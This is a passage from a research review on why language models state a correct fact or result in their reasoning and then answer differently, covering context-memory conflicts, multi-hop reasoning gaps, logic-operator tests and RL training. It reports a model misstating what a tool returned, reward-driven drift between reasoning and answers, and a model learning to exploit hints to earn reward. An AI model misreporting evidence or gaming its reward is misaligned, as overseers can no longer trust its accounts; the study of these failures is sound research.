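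Anthropic's later system cards track broader behaviours, so their counts don't measure how often a learned answer overrides a stated fact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem on which the model changed its answer 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5. It had found a defensible argument for each, so it was undecided between two readings of the problem, not overriding a calculated answer with a memorised one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counts instances of sustained uncertainty and outbursts of frustration in training, and says that their root cause is still uncertain.

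A second case from the Opus 4.6 card shows a similar competition with a different source. A tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The attribution graph showed that attention to the tool's output promoted 492 as the next token, while attention to the user's description of the program promoted 491, which the model had already worked out while reading that description.

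Anthropic concluded that the model wrote 491 because its earlier computation outweighed the tool's output, not because it intended to deceive. Features related to deception did become active after it had written the number. The model had calculated 491 from the prompt rather than learned it in training, but the case still shows that a large current model can override text in its input with an answer that appears nowhere in that input. When this happens, the model can give the right number and still misreport the evidence.

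### Testing the conflict with false statements

Training transcripts with known errors are rare, so most researchers create a conflict between the input and what the model has learned. They put a false statement in the input, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and ask for the capital of Poland. If the model answers London, it has followed the input, and if it answers Warsaw, it has relied on learned knowledge. Yu and colleagues tested small models this way in 2023 and found that they were more likely to give the learned answer for countries and cities that appear often in training text.

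Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 47,299 prompts about capitals and five smaller sets of facts. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. The rate was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for company founders.

A low rate of learned answers can mean that a model never learned the facts, rather than that it followed the text. The smaller Pythia models and all the GPT-2 models could not name the authors in the book questions even without a false statement, so they had no learned answer to override it. This also complicates the finding that larger models relied more on memory (a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the tests, where 1 would be a perfect match), because larger models knew more of the facts to begin with.

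Seventeen of the 31 models gave the memorised capital more often for countries that people write about more. A country's familiarity made almost no difference in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even obscure facts firmly. But they measured familiarity by how common a country's name is in general text, which may not match how common it was in Qwen3-32B's training data.

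The balance between text and memory also changed with small differences in the prompt:

- **Wording of the question.** Asking for the capital directly or having the model complete a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.
- **Supporting text.** Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it made every model more likely to follow it.
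- **Unrelated text.** Adding about 128 tokens on plant cells between the statement and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of following the statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of text lowered the rate, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively.

A learned answer therefore has no fixed strength that a stated fact must exceed. The same fact might override the learned answer when the model states it right before answering, but not when two more sentences of reasoning come in between, or the reverse. This is a reason to measure the margin shift in the original text rather than in a tidied-up version.

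Fouilhé and colleagues also used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into scores as if that layer were the last. The gap between the scores for the memorised answer and the answer in the input became clear only in the second half of the layers. This fits the idea that the two answers compete late in the computation, though the method only shows when the preference becomes readable and can't identify its cause.

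### What models write when they face a conflict

These tests mostly ask for a short answer, but *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined what models write before they answer. It builds on the same researcher's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which found that models are less likely to follow text that contradicts a learned fact when they are more certain of that fact. Llama, for example, followed the text 85% of the time when its certainty was low and 54% when it was high.

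The newer study used 200 factual questions, half about subjects with the most views on Wikipedia and half about those with the fewest. Each question came with a plausible wrong answer. The eight systems tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its reasoning feature on and off. They answered under three kinds of instruction:

1. The conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then said that a source gave a different one.
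2. The model had to answer only from the document.
3. The model had to answer from its own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

Each time, the model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

For the obscure questions, Jeripity Venkata compared the first and third conditions and found 71 pairs in which the same model followed the false source in one and rejected it in the other. A program removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the two pieces of reasoning were. These pairs averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions, so the models had written much the same reasoning before giving opposite answers.

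One pair of responses came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and concerned the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the false source called a politician. Both times, Claude wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer, had discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki and taught guitar or ran a music school. In one response it then rejected "politician". In the other it suggested there might be another Tsutomu Seki and went with the source. The second response is a fact-answer mismatch, but there the supplied text overrode a fact Claude had learned.

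Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain of thought displays what the model knows, and that the displayed facts stay much the same whatever the model decides. This doesn't show that the model ignored them. The instructions differed between the two conditions, so the facts could have favoured the right answer equally strongly both times while the instructions changed the result. The similarity score also mainly reflects subject matter, and may barely distinguish "this is a politician" from "this is not a politician". GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer changed.

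The confidence ratings give a little more evidence that the strength of learned knowledge matters. On the obscure questions, models that had known the answer beforehand tended to rate their confidence higher, and models were more likely to reject the false source when their confidence was higher. The correlation between prior knowledge and confidence was only 0.134, so prior knowledge accounted for about 2% of the variation in confidence.

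Outright contradictions were very rare. Among 2,263 responses that followed the false source, the study confirmed only one, from Gemini, in which the reasoning concluded that the source was wrong. But in roughly 1,560 of those responses the model had to use the document, so it had a real choice in only about 700. The search was also for reasoning that rejected the source, while the Seki response only states facts that count against the answer.

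Pressure from a user can also override correct reasoning, even with no document in the input. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied reasoning models under such pressure and found cases in which the reasoning reached the right answer but the model then gave a wrong one. These errors were concentrated in the rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong answer letter. A wrong answer after correct reasoning therefore does not by itself show that learned knowledge caused the error.

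### Do these results apply to facts the model wrote itself?

Most of these experiments pair a false statement in the input with a true learned answer, whereas a mismatch caused by learned knowledge involves a true statement and a false learned answer. Ignoring a false statement is often sensible, especially when the prompt warns of errors, but there is no such reason to ignore a true statement the model wrote itself. Results from false documents may therefore exaggerate how easily a learned answer overrides a fact the model has just stated.

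*Blinded by Generated Contexts (2024)* gives some direct evidence that models treat their own text differently from other text. It gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models two passages for each question, one written by the model and one from Wikipedia. Only one of the two passages led to the correct answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91% of the time when its own passage was the right one. When the Wikipedia passage was the right one, GPT-4 answered correctly only 18% of the time, although it had answered all of those questions correctly when given that passage alone.

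The preference persisted when the generated passage disagreed with the model's learned answer, so agreement with memory doesn't fully explain it. The researchers say it also arose because generated passages resembled the question more closely and the Wikipedia passages were often cut off mid-thought. Most models also preferred their own passages to those of other models. These results suggest that a self-written fact has more influence than the same fact from a document, though the experiment set two passages against each other rather than a passage against memory.

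When a model recalls a fact and writes it down, the fact and the wrong answer both come from its weights. If the same training left it with a weak memory of the fact and a strong association with the wrong answer, writing the fact down may not prevent the wrong answer. A calculated result, like the 24 in the geometry problem, is different because the model worked it out from the question.

The experiments with supplied facts show that learned answers can override text, but until someone runs a direct test, their percentages shouldn't be read as rates for facts that models write themselves. None of these studies ran such a test, which would collect real mismatches, present the same fact in the model's own reasoning, in a user's message and in a document, and compare the margin shifts.

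The explanation is plausible for Crystal's anemometer answer, since Crystal could have drawn on a learned association between weather instruments and air pressure when it answered. It is less convincing for InstructGPT's answer about George Atzerodt. Few texts compare Atzerodt's age with Andrew Johnson's, so the model probably had no strong learned answer. It did have to compare two dates, and may have made its mistake there.

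## Does the model fail to draw the conclusion that the fact supports?

A stated fact may support the right answer only when combined with something the model hasn't stated. If the model doesn't supply that missing step, the fact may not affect its answer, even when no strong learned answer competes with it.

The question "What comes from cows?" in the 2023 Crystal paper by Liu and colleagues needs a step like this. Its eight options include "pork", "can be organic", "holding nutrients", "drinking water" and "nutritious fluid". Crystal wrote "Cows produce milk" and correctly chose "nutritious fluid". The statement contains neither word of that option, so it helps only when combined with the fact that milk is a nutritious fluid, which Crystal did not write.

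A model that stopped at "milk" could easily go wrong, because milk can be organic and also contains nutrients. Even Crystal's right answer doesn't prove that it took the step, since a loose association between "milk" and "nutritious" might have been enough. Crystal couldn't write the step down, because it outputs only a letter when it answers. A model that writes a chain of thought can state the second fact too, but it may stop before doing so.

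### Kinds of link between a fact and an answer

The links below come from the two papers by Liu and colleagues, except for the last one, which comes from Ye and Durrett.

| Question | Stated fact | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| What did helping at a senior center bring her? | People who help others are usually happier | Being happier means having more happiness (another form of the word) |
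| What do sponges mainly eat? | Sponges eat bacteria and other tiny organisms | Plankton are tiny organisms (a second fact) |
| Where does Paul get carrots without driving? | Carrots are stored in the refrigerator | The refrigerator is at home (a condition in the question) |
| Do golfers try to get a higher total than others? | The player with the lowest score wins | Aiming low is the opposite of aiming high (negation) |
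| "Children" means how many or more kids? | The word "child" means one kid | "Children" is plural, so the number is one higher |
| What does an anemometer measure? | Wind speed and direction | Air pressure is not on that list, and only one option is right (comparison of lists, then elimination) |
| Was Atzerodt or Johnson older? | Their birth dates | The person with the earlier date is older (comparison) |

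Matching words would be enough to make some of these links but would be misleading for others. The statement about the word "child" contains "one", the wrong option that T5-11b rated slightly more likely without the statement. Adding the statement raised the probability of the right answer, "two", from 0.35 to 0.91. The model must have done more than match words, although Liu and colleagues chose this example because the statement had corrected the model's answer.

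A model's ability to combine two facts can depend heavily on the kind of answer that connects them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. To answer, a model must recall an unstated middle answer, in this case the year. The best models combined the facts correctly 80% of the time when the middle answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

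### When the model has every fact it needs

If a missing fact were the only problem, supplying all the necessary facts should remove nearly all the errors. The QASC dataset allows a direct test, because each question comes with two facts that together answer it. In 2021, Liu and colleagues gave these facts to T5-11b and to a version further trained on question answering. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 76.9% for the original model and from 81.8% to 90.1% for the further-trained one, so the facts removed only about half of each model's errors.

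The tuned model did better without the facts than the untuned model did with them. Tuning may have taught it some of the facts, but the untuned model probably also had trouble connecting facts to options, or choosing among eight options at all. T5 dates from 2019, so the remaining error rates of 23% and 10% are weak evidence about current models.

Giving newer models the facts they need also helps, but not always enough. *DocScope* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models the right pages, then the right regions of those pages, and finally the facts. The facts produced the largest gain in accuracy for all four models, but *DocScope* concludes that reasoning ability still limited some of them. *PRISM* (2025) describes a system that searches for evidence before answering. On multi-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset, 181 of the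 system's answers did not exactly match the answer key, and in about 53% of these cases it had found all the evidence it needed. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the number of real errors is probably lower.

Models that answer wrongly with all the evidence present may ignore the evidence rather than fail to reason from it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models of up to 7 billion parameters a passage that contained the answer, so there was little left to infer. A program sorted 2,588 of their failures. In 61% to 100% of these, depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which suggests that the models had ignored it.

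### The TRACK benchmark

TRACK separates the use of facts from the correctness of the answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, built it from 1,500 questions, 500 in each of three domains:

- **WIKI** has questions that follow a chain of facts, such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born.
- **CODE** has programming tasks that require particular functions from software libraries, where a model may remember an outdated function.
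- **MATH** has problems in several steps, each of which counts as a fact.

The test first identifies which facts each model lacks. Each question is split into the facts it requires, four or five on average, and the model is quizzed on each fact ten times. A fact counts as known if the model's most frequent answer is correct. The model then answers the full question, first unaided and then with the facts it lacks added after the question. These added facts often conflict with what the model learned in training, so it can also err by giving the answer it learned instead of using the text.

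GPT-5-mini scores the responses on two measures. *Full Knowledge Entailment* requires the written reasoning to entail every required fact, including those the model already knew. *Holistic Pass* also requires the right answer. The difference between the two is the share of questions on which the reasoning entails all the required facts but the answer is wrong. The table gives both measures, in per cent, for models that received the facts they lacked.

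| Model | WIKI, all facts | WIKI, all facts and right answer | CODE, all facts | CODE, all facts and right answer | MATH, all facts | MATH, all facts and right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 13.2 | 13.1 | 51.9 | 18.1 | 46.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 87.2 | 83.6 | 59.6 | 18.3 | 66.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 27.8 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.5 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
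| o4-mini | 79.9 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 40.6 | 87.3 | 87.2 |

For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the difference is 36.4 percentage points on CODE but only 0.3 on WIKI and 0.1 on MATH. Much of this contrast probably arises because some facts come closer to giving the answer than others. The last fact in a WIKI chain usually is the answer, so reasoning that entails every fact usually entails the answer too. On CODE, the facts only describe how to call certain functions, and a program can call them all correctly and still do the wrong thing. Some correct programs may also have been marked wrong, because problems with the test software led Feng and colleagues to have GPT-5-mini judge whether a program would pass.

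Supplying the missing facts on WIKI raised Holistic Pass from 4.5% to 83.6% for Qwen-3 1.7B and from 22.9% to 70.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 12.5% to 13.1% for Llama 3.2 11B. Llama's reasoning rarely entailed all the facts, so its main problem came before any final inference.

The gains on CODE and MATH were small, but the models already knew more of the facts in those domains, so the test had fewer missing facts to supply. Feng and colleagues also report that correct facts can make performance worse. When they simply added the facts after the question, every fall was within the margin of error. But some models did clearly worse on MATH with a method that splits the question into parts and looks up the facts in an external memory, which lowered Qwen-3 8B's Holistic Pass from 68.8% to 49.5%. The largest falls, also on MATH, came when the two smallest Qwen models thought for longer,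 though the scoring may partly explain them. Qwen-3 1.7B's Holistic Pass fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, yet its share of right answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The judge found all the required facts in far fewer of its responses, perhaps because the model had left out steps or solved the problem another way.

A model can therefore get a low entailment score because it left a fact out of its text, even if it used the fact. Some of the facts were also unnecessary. Two language models that checked the data labeled an average of 88% of the facts as necessary.

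Irrelevant facts made the task harder for some models. When Feng and colleagues mixed in the missing facts from 500 questions, Qwen-3 1.7B's score on WIKI fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. One missed step often left the rest of the chain incomplete. Averaged over all models, the first fact that the reasoning failed to entail accounted for 7.9–14.6% of facts, depending on the domain, and later facts in the same chains accounted for another 7.6–32.2%.

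### Answering both parts but not the whole

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models could often answer two simple questions but not the question that combined them. They called this the *compositionality gap*:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined answer wrong} \mid \text{both parts right}).$$

A model with this gap may store in its weights who wrote a book and when that author was born, yet fail to connect the two facts and give the birth year of the book's author.

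In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models on four tasks, including this one. The gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. The difference between DeepSeek's models was smaller, with a gap of 41% for V3 and 31% for the reasoning model, R1.

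The gap persists in 2026. *Omanic* (2026) reports that models answering directly got only about 60% of the multi-step questions whose parts they had all answered correctly. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed on up to 18% of combined questions after answering both parts correctly.

The newest models are much better at combining facts silently. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the number of representatives Colorado has?" Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-step questions right. These figures aren't limited to questions whose parts the model could answer, so they don't directly measure the gap. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* found that GPT-5.5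 scored 63% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, again without written reasoning.

#### Why a model may know both facts and not connect them

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained models on invented facts, for example that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. When the two facts appeared in separate training documents, the models learned both but did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They usually succeeded when they could write "Hay" first.

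Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ, but needs "Hay" as an input to look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name makes it an input. On this account, writing a fact such as "Cows produce milk" already solves half the problem, because the model can then look up what it has learned about milk.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more specific version of this problem in small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The models learned all the single facts and saw some of them combined in training. They could make new combinations if the second fact had served as a second step in training, but otherwise stayed near chance. The lower layers found the middle answer correctly, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up another fact.

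Passing the information through the same layers a second time largely fixed this. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, suggests that a similar looped design helps explain Astra's ability, but this is a hypothesis, since outsiders can't inspect the model's internals.

#### When both facts are in the text

These experiments test recall from the weights, but in a fact-answer mismatch at least one fact is already in the input, which usually makes the task easier. When both of Balesni and colleagues' invented facts were in the prompt, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine them without written reasoning, even if the prompt also included facts about ten other couples. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with every fact it needed. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly.

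Smaller models without chat training can still fail to combine two facts when the prompt states both. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a prompt of seven short sentences that gave three people's birth years, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people, and asked when one of those other three was born. Guessing would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

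### Supplying the missing step

A tester can distinguish a missing step from an overridden fact by adding the step and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes "Cows produce milk" and then answers "pork". If adding "Milk is a nutritious fluid" corrects the answer, the model was probably missing that step. If the answer is still "pork", a learned association may be overriding both statements, or the model may not be using them.

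The added sentence contains the words of the right option, so it might help through word overlap alone. Running the question with each sentence separately controls for this. Let $k$ be the stated fact and $l$ the linking fact. The extra effect of having both is

$$I = m(k,l) - m(k) - m(l) + m(\varnothing),$$

where $m$ is the answer margin. The table shows two possible results with invented margins.

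| Input | Step was missing | Fact was overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −3 | −8 |
| With "Cows produce milk" | −3 | −5 |
| With "Milk is a nutritious fluid" | −2 | −7 |
| With both | +4 | −4 |
| Extra effect of both, $I$ | +6 | 0 |

In the middle column, the stated fact has no effect on its own but a large effect once the link is present. In the right column, the fact moves the margin by 3 even without the link, so the model has evidently connected it with the answer, but "pork" started too far ahead for the fact to overcome. Real results may be a mixture of these two cases.

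Another test is to replace cows with an invented animal. If the model reads "Zorbs produce milk" and correctly says that a nutritious fluid comes from zorbs, it can draw the conclusion, and a learned association with cows is the more likely cause of the original error. The tester should also ask separately whether milk is a nutritious fluid, because a model that doesn't know this is missing a fact it needs to draw the conclusion.

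Subramani's questions for GPT-6 Astra show how giving a model the answers to intermediate steps can help locate where it has difficulty. The hardest version asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model has to find Einstein's birth city, the longest river there, the capital farthest downstream on that river, and the person its airport is named after. Without written reasoning, Astra got this right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 62% when the question named the city (Ulm), 70% when it named the river (the Danube), and 100% when it named the capital (Belgrade). With 20 to 50 samples per version, the difference between 62% and 70% could easily be chance. Naming Ulm and naming Belgrade seem to have helped most, though each change also left fewer steps to get wrong.

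Adding the missing step to the original text is better than splitting the question into separate tasks. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) split questions into steps and gave each step only its correct facts and the previous step's answer. Six models averaged 0.520 this way, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.578 when they received all the context at once. When a question is split, an early mistake carries over to every later step, so a low score doesn't show that the missing step was harmless.

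For Crystal's anemometer answer, the missing step would be using the fact to rule out an option. If Crystal skipped that step, stating the fact could have left its ranking of the options unchanged. That would explain why the fact didn't help, but not why Crystal ranked air pressure first to begin with.

The explanation fits InstructGPT's answer about George Atzerodt better. The model had copied both birth dates correctly and only had to compare them. It may have skipped the comparison and guessed, or it may have taken the later year to mean the older person. Adding "Johnson was born before Atzerodt" would help distinguish these errors. If the model had only failed to compare the dates, it should then switch to Johnson. If it still answered Atzerodt, it might be failing to infer that the person born earlier is older.

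## Can a model reach the right conclusion and still give the wrong answer?

InstructGPT may have got the question about George Atzerodt wrong because it never compared the two birth dates. In the geometry transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the area was 24 and then answered 48, so a missing comparison can't explain its error.

A memorised number probably caused that error. But researchers have reported similar errors on new logic problems, which have no well-known answers to memorise, and in models that answer questions about images. Some of these reports are weaker than they first appear, because the model may have written its answer before its reasoning, or the researchers may have drawn the right conclusion from its text when the model itself did not.

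### The Novel Operator Test

Rao and colleagues built the *Novel Operator Test* from Boolean operators. Each operator takes two inputs, both either True or False, and returns True or False according to a four-row table. AND, for example, returns True only if both inputs are True. The test has four familiar operators (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN) and four with invented names and less familiar tables (BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM). BLIF returns True only if its first input is True and its second is False. A ninth operator, ZENT, has an invented name but the same table as XOR, which returns True if exactly one input is True. Any difference in accuracy between ZENT and XOR should therefore come from the name.

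In each problem, the model gets the operator's table and a value for each letter, and must find the result of a chain such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. A chain's depth is the number of times the operator appears in it, from 1 to 10. The example table shows the steps of a ZENT chain of depth 7, with values chosen for illustration. Each step combines the result so far with the next value.

| Step | Result so far | Next value | ZENT returns |
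|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True (A) | False (B) | True |
| 2 | True | True (C) | False |
| 3 | False | True (D) | True |
| 4 | True | False (E) | True |
| 5 | True | True (F) | False |
| 6 | False | False (G) | False |
| 7 | False | True (H) | True |

The correct answer is True. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors at this depth, and in every one it wrote all seven steps correctly but answered "False." It made no errors on problems whose correct answer was False.

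Ten of the errors were on ZENT, eight each on IF-THEN and DREM, and five on TARN, with 50 problems per operator. Claude made no errors on XOR, which has the same truth table as ZENT. Rao and colleagues conclude from their comparisons of XOR and ZENT that an unfamiliar name does not by itself impair reasoning. At this depth, though, a gap of ten errors to none would be unlikely by chance.

The researchers also mixed different operators in one chain to check whether the errors came from repeating the same one. Claude made 19 errors on these chains, and the steps were again correct in 17 of them.

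The other models mostly failed by answering without working through the steps. At depth 2, GPT-4o got only 36% of the TARN problems right, with responses averaging 5 tokens. In a separate run, asking it to show its work raised its TARN score from 33% to 100%. Llama 3.1 70B got 40% of the QUEX problems right at depth 9. Its wrong responses averaged 2 tokens and its right ones 340. These errors include no stated reasoning for the answer to contradict, so almost all the evidence for correct steps followed by a wrong answer comes from Claude Sonnet 4.

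One apparent failure was caused by a limit on response length. With responses limited to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR problems at depth 5 but only 44% on ZENT problems. The unfamiliar name led it to write longer responses, which the limit cut off before the answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it got every ZENT problem right.

### Did the answer come before the steps?

Rao and colleagues conclude that Claude reasoned soundly but made the error when producing its output. Their results support this, since in fresh conversations Claude recovered the right value in all 31 cases and GPT-4o did so in 30.

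The second result comes from a prompt that forced the model to look up each step. The prompt specified which row of the table to find at each step, left a blank for the result, and ended with a line for the final answer. On a new set of 300 problems of depth 7, Claude made 34 errors with the standard prompt and none with the look-up prompt.

Both results would also fit the simpler explanation that Claude answered before it reasoned. The standard prompt's instruction was to answer with only "True" or "False", yet Claude's wrong responses were about 350 tokens long. If Claude followed the instruction first and showed its work afterwards, the seven correct steps came too late to affect its answer of "False". The error would then be early commitment, or just a bad guess, rather than a fact-answer mismatch.

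If Claude instead wrote the steps first and "False" last, it had its own correct result in its input and still gave the opposite answer, which would be the failure Rao and colleagues describe. Counting correct steps can't show which order Claude used, because the steps are equally correct either way.

Several details fit the answer-first explanation well:

- **The direction of the errors.** A model that tends to write "False" when it hasn't worked out the answer will be right whenever the answer is False and wrong on some of the rest. A slip in copying the last result would more naturally go both ways. About half of the ZENT problems should have the answer True, so Claude's ten errors amount to roughly 40% of those.
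- **The difference between XOR and ZENT.** A chain of XORs is True if an odd number of its values are True, so a model that recognises XOR can get the answer by counting. Claude may have been able to answer XOR problems straight away, but not the same problems under an unfamiliar name.
- **The recovery at depth 8.** Claude's accuracy dipped at depth 7 and recovered fully at depth 8. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more cautious with longer chains. One form of caution would be to write the steps before the answer.

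GPT-4o's accuracy showed a similar dip at depth 2, where it often answered immediately. At that depth, it got 62% of XOR problems right with one-token responses and 82% of ZENT problems right with responses averaging 52 tokens. Its accuracy had largely recovered on both by depth 3. Depth 7 may have been where Claude still sometimes answered first even though the chain was too long for that to work reliably.

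None of this is conclusive, but it affects how to interpret the look-up prompt. The prompt made the model write out each row, dropped the instruction to answer in one word, and put the answer at the end. Any of these changes could have removed the errors. A cleaner test would let the model write its steps freely and change only whether the answer comes first or last.

Rao and colleagues also argue that the errors come from a structural property of how models generate text, partly because the pattern was stable across temperature settings from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. But fewer than half of the original errors recurred at temperature 0. On the other problems, "False" was probably not Claude's most likely answer, and random sampling produced the error. A structural explanation would also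 have to account for why the errors disappeared at depth 8, where the model generates text in the same way.

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic had retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its API, so outside researchers can no longer access that model to run the cleaner test. The paper also shows how easily a flaw in a prompt can be mistaken for a trait of the model. An earlier version had reported that Sonnet 4 commented on certain logic problems instead of solving them. The program that wrote those problems had garbled some of the made-up words, which broke the logical chains, and Sonnet 4's comments had correctly identified the breaks. After the fault was corrected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the chain.

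### Models that learn from the answer alone

Training can also make a model's answer depend less on its reasoning. In reinforcement learning (training with rewards), developers often check only the final answer, so a response can earn the reward even if its reasoning reaches one number and its final answer is a different number that matches the answer key.

Developers now use this method to train many models that read both images and text. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of the result. One model reasoned that a line on a ruler was about 5 cm long and then answered 4. Another correctly solved 2z − 15 = 7 to get z = 11, found that 11 was not among the options and chose 12.

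Jia and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One rewarded only the final answer, while the other, AutoRubric, also rewarded the reasoning for including certain steps. To find those steps, the researchers sampled eight attempts at each training problem and kept the correct ones. If there were more than three correct attempts, a language model listed the steps they had in common. During training, a second language model checked what share of these steps each new response contained.

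At several points in training, the researchers sampled 100 responses to problems from MathVision, a set of mathematics questions with pictures. With answer-only rewards, the reasoning and the answer disagreed in more than 20% of responses, and the share grew during training. With AutoRubric, it stayed around 10%. In samples of 100, chance alone could shift a 20% rate by about eight points either way, so the gap between the methods is more reliable than the exact rates.

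In their main tests, Jia and colleagues had a language model judge whether the conclusion of each response's reasoning matched its final answer, without showing it the answer key. They checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. More than 90% of the mismatches it reported were real, and it found more than 85% of the real mismatches. Both percentages are rough because they are based only on the mismatches in those 100 responses.

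#### Which of the two was right?

When a model's reasoning and answer disagree, the reasoning may be right and the answer wrong, the answer may be right and the reasoning wrong, or both may be wrong in different ways. Jia and colleagues report how often a right answer contradicted the reasoning. Across five benchmarks, this happened in 3.8% of all responses before training, 6.7% after answer-only training and 2.0% after AutoRubric training. One would expect the increase after answer-only training, since its reward ignores the reasoning.

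On MathVision, the reasoning and the answer didn't match in around 10% of the AutoRubric model's responses. Only about 1.4% of its responses had a mismatch and a correct answer, so most of the mismatches must have ended in a wrong answer. But the model got only about 30% of MathVision right, so in many of these cases the reasoning had probably reached a wrong conclusion too. The model could have reached the right conclusion and then given a wrong answer in anywhere from close to zero to about 9% of its responses.

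The same problem affects *RIGHT ANSWERS, WRONG REASONS*, which tests models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. A second model read only the reasoning and judged whether it showed an understanding of the rule. In 38% of 480 evaluations, that judgement didn't match whether the answer was correct. This figure includes both cases where the reasoning showed understanding but the answer was wrong and cases where the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right. Even the first group differs from Claude's logic errors, because a model that has understood a rule can still make a mistake when applying it to a new case.

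#### A second study of image-and-text models

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found the same drift in questions about counting and the positions of objects. They trained the same base model as Jia and colleagues, rewarding it for giving the right answer in the right format. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the reasoning agreed with the answer less often. Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, sometimes more than they did when the training data changed.

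They used Qwen3-32B as the judge and had two other language models repeat its work. All three gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark. That agreement is high, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, because all three models may misread an unclear response in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues also tested five published models that other groups had trained from the same base. In one test, they began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture and let it continue. Some models still gave the right answer even though their reasoning supported the wrong one. The models whose accuracy held up best in such tests also most often gave answers that contradicted their reasoning, even on unaltered questions. These cases are the reverse of stating a correct fact and then answering wrongly. A model that can disregard false reasoning may also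 be able to disregard true reasoning, but the test doesn't show how often that happens.

Closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, contradicted their reasoning much less. But the comparison may make them look more consistent than they are. These models usually reason privately before they respond, so they may have settled on an answer before writing the reasoning that the judge read, and reasoning written to fit an answer will naturally agree with it.

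To prevent the drift, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was right and its reasoning supported that answer. This kept the reasoning and answer in agreement. But when they also added helpful and misleading hints to the training questions, the model learned to follow the helpful hints, which was an easy way to earn the full reward, and did not learn to tell them from the misleading ones. Training can therefore make reasoning and answers agree without improving the reasoning.

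### The bandit experiment

The bandit problems of Schmied and colleagues seem to show the same failure in a model that chooses actions. The options here are buttons, and the player tries to collect as much as possible in 50 presses. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to use a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound). It gives each button $a$ a score,

$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$
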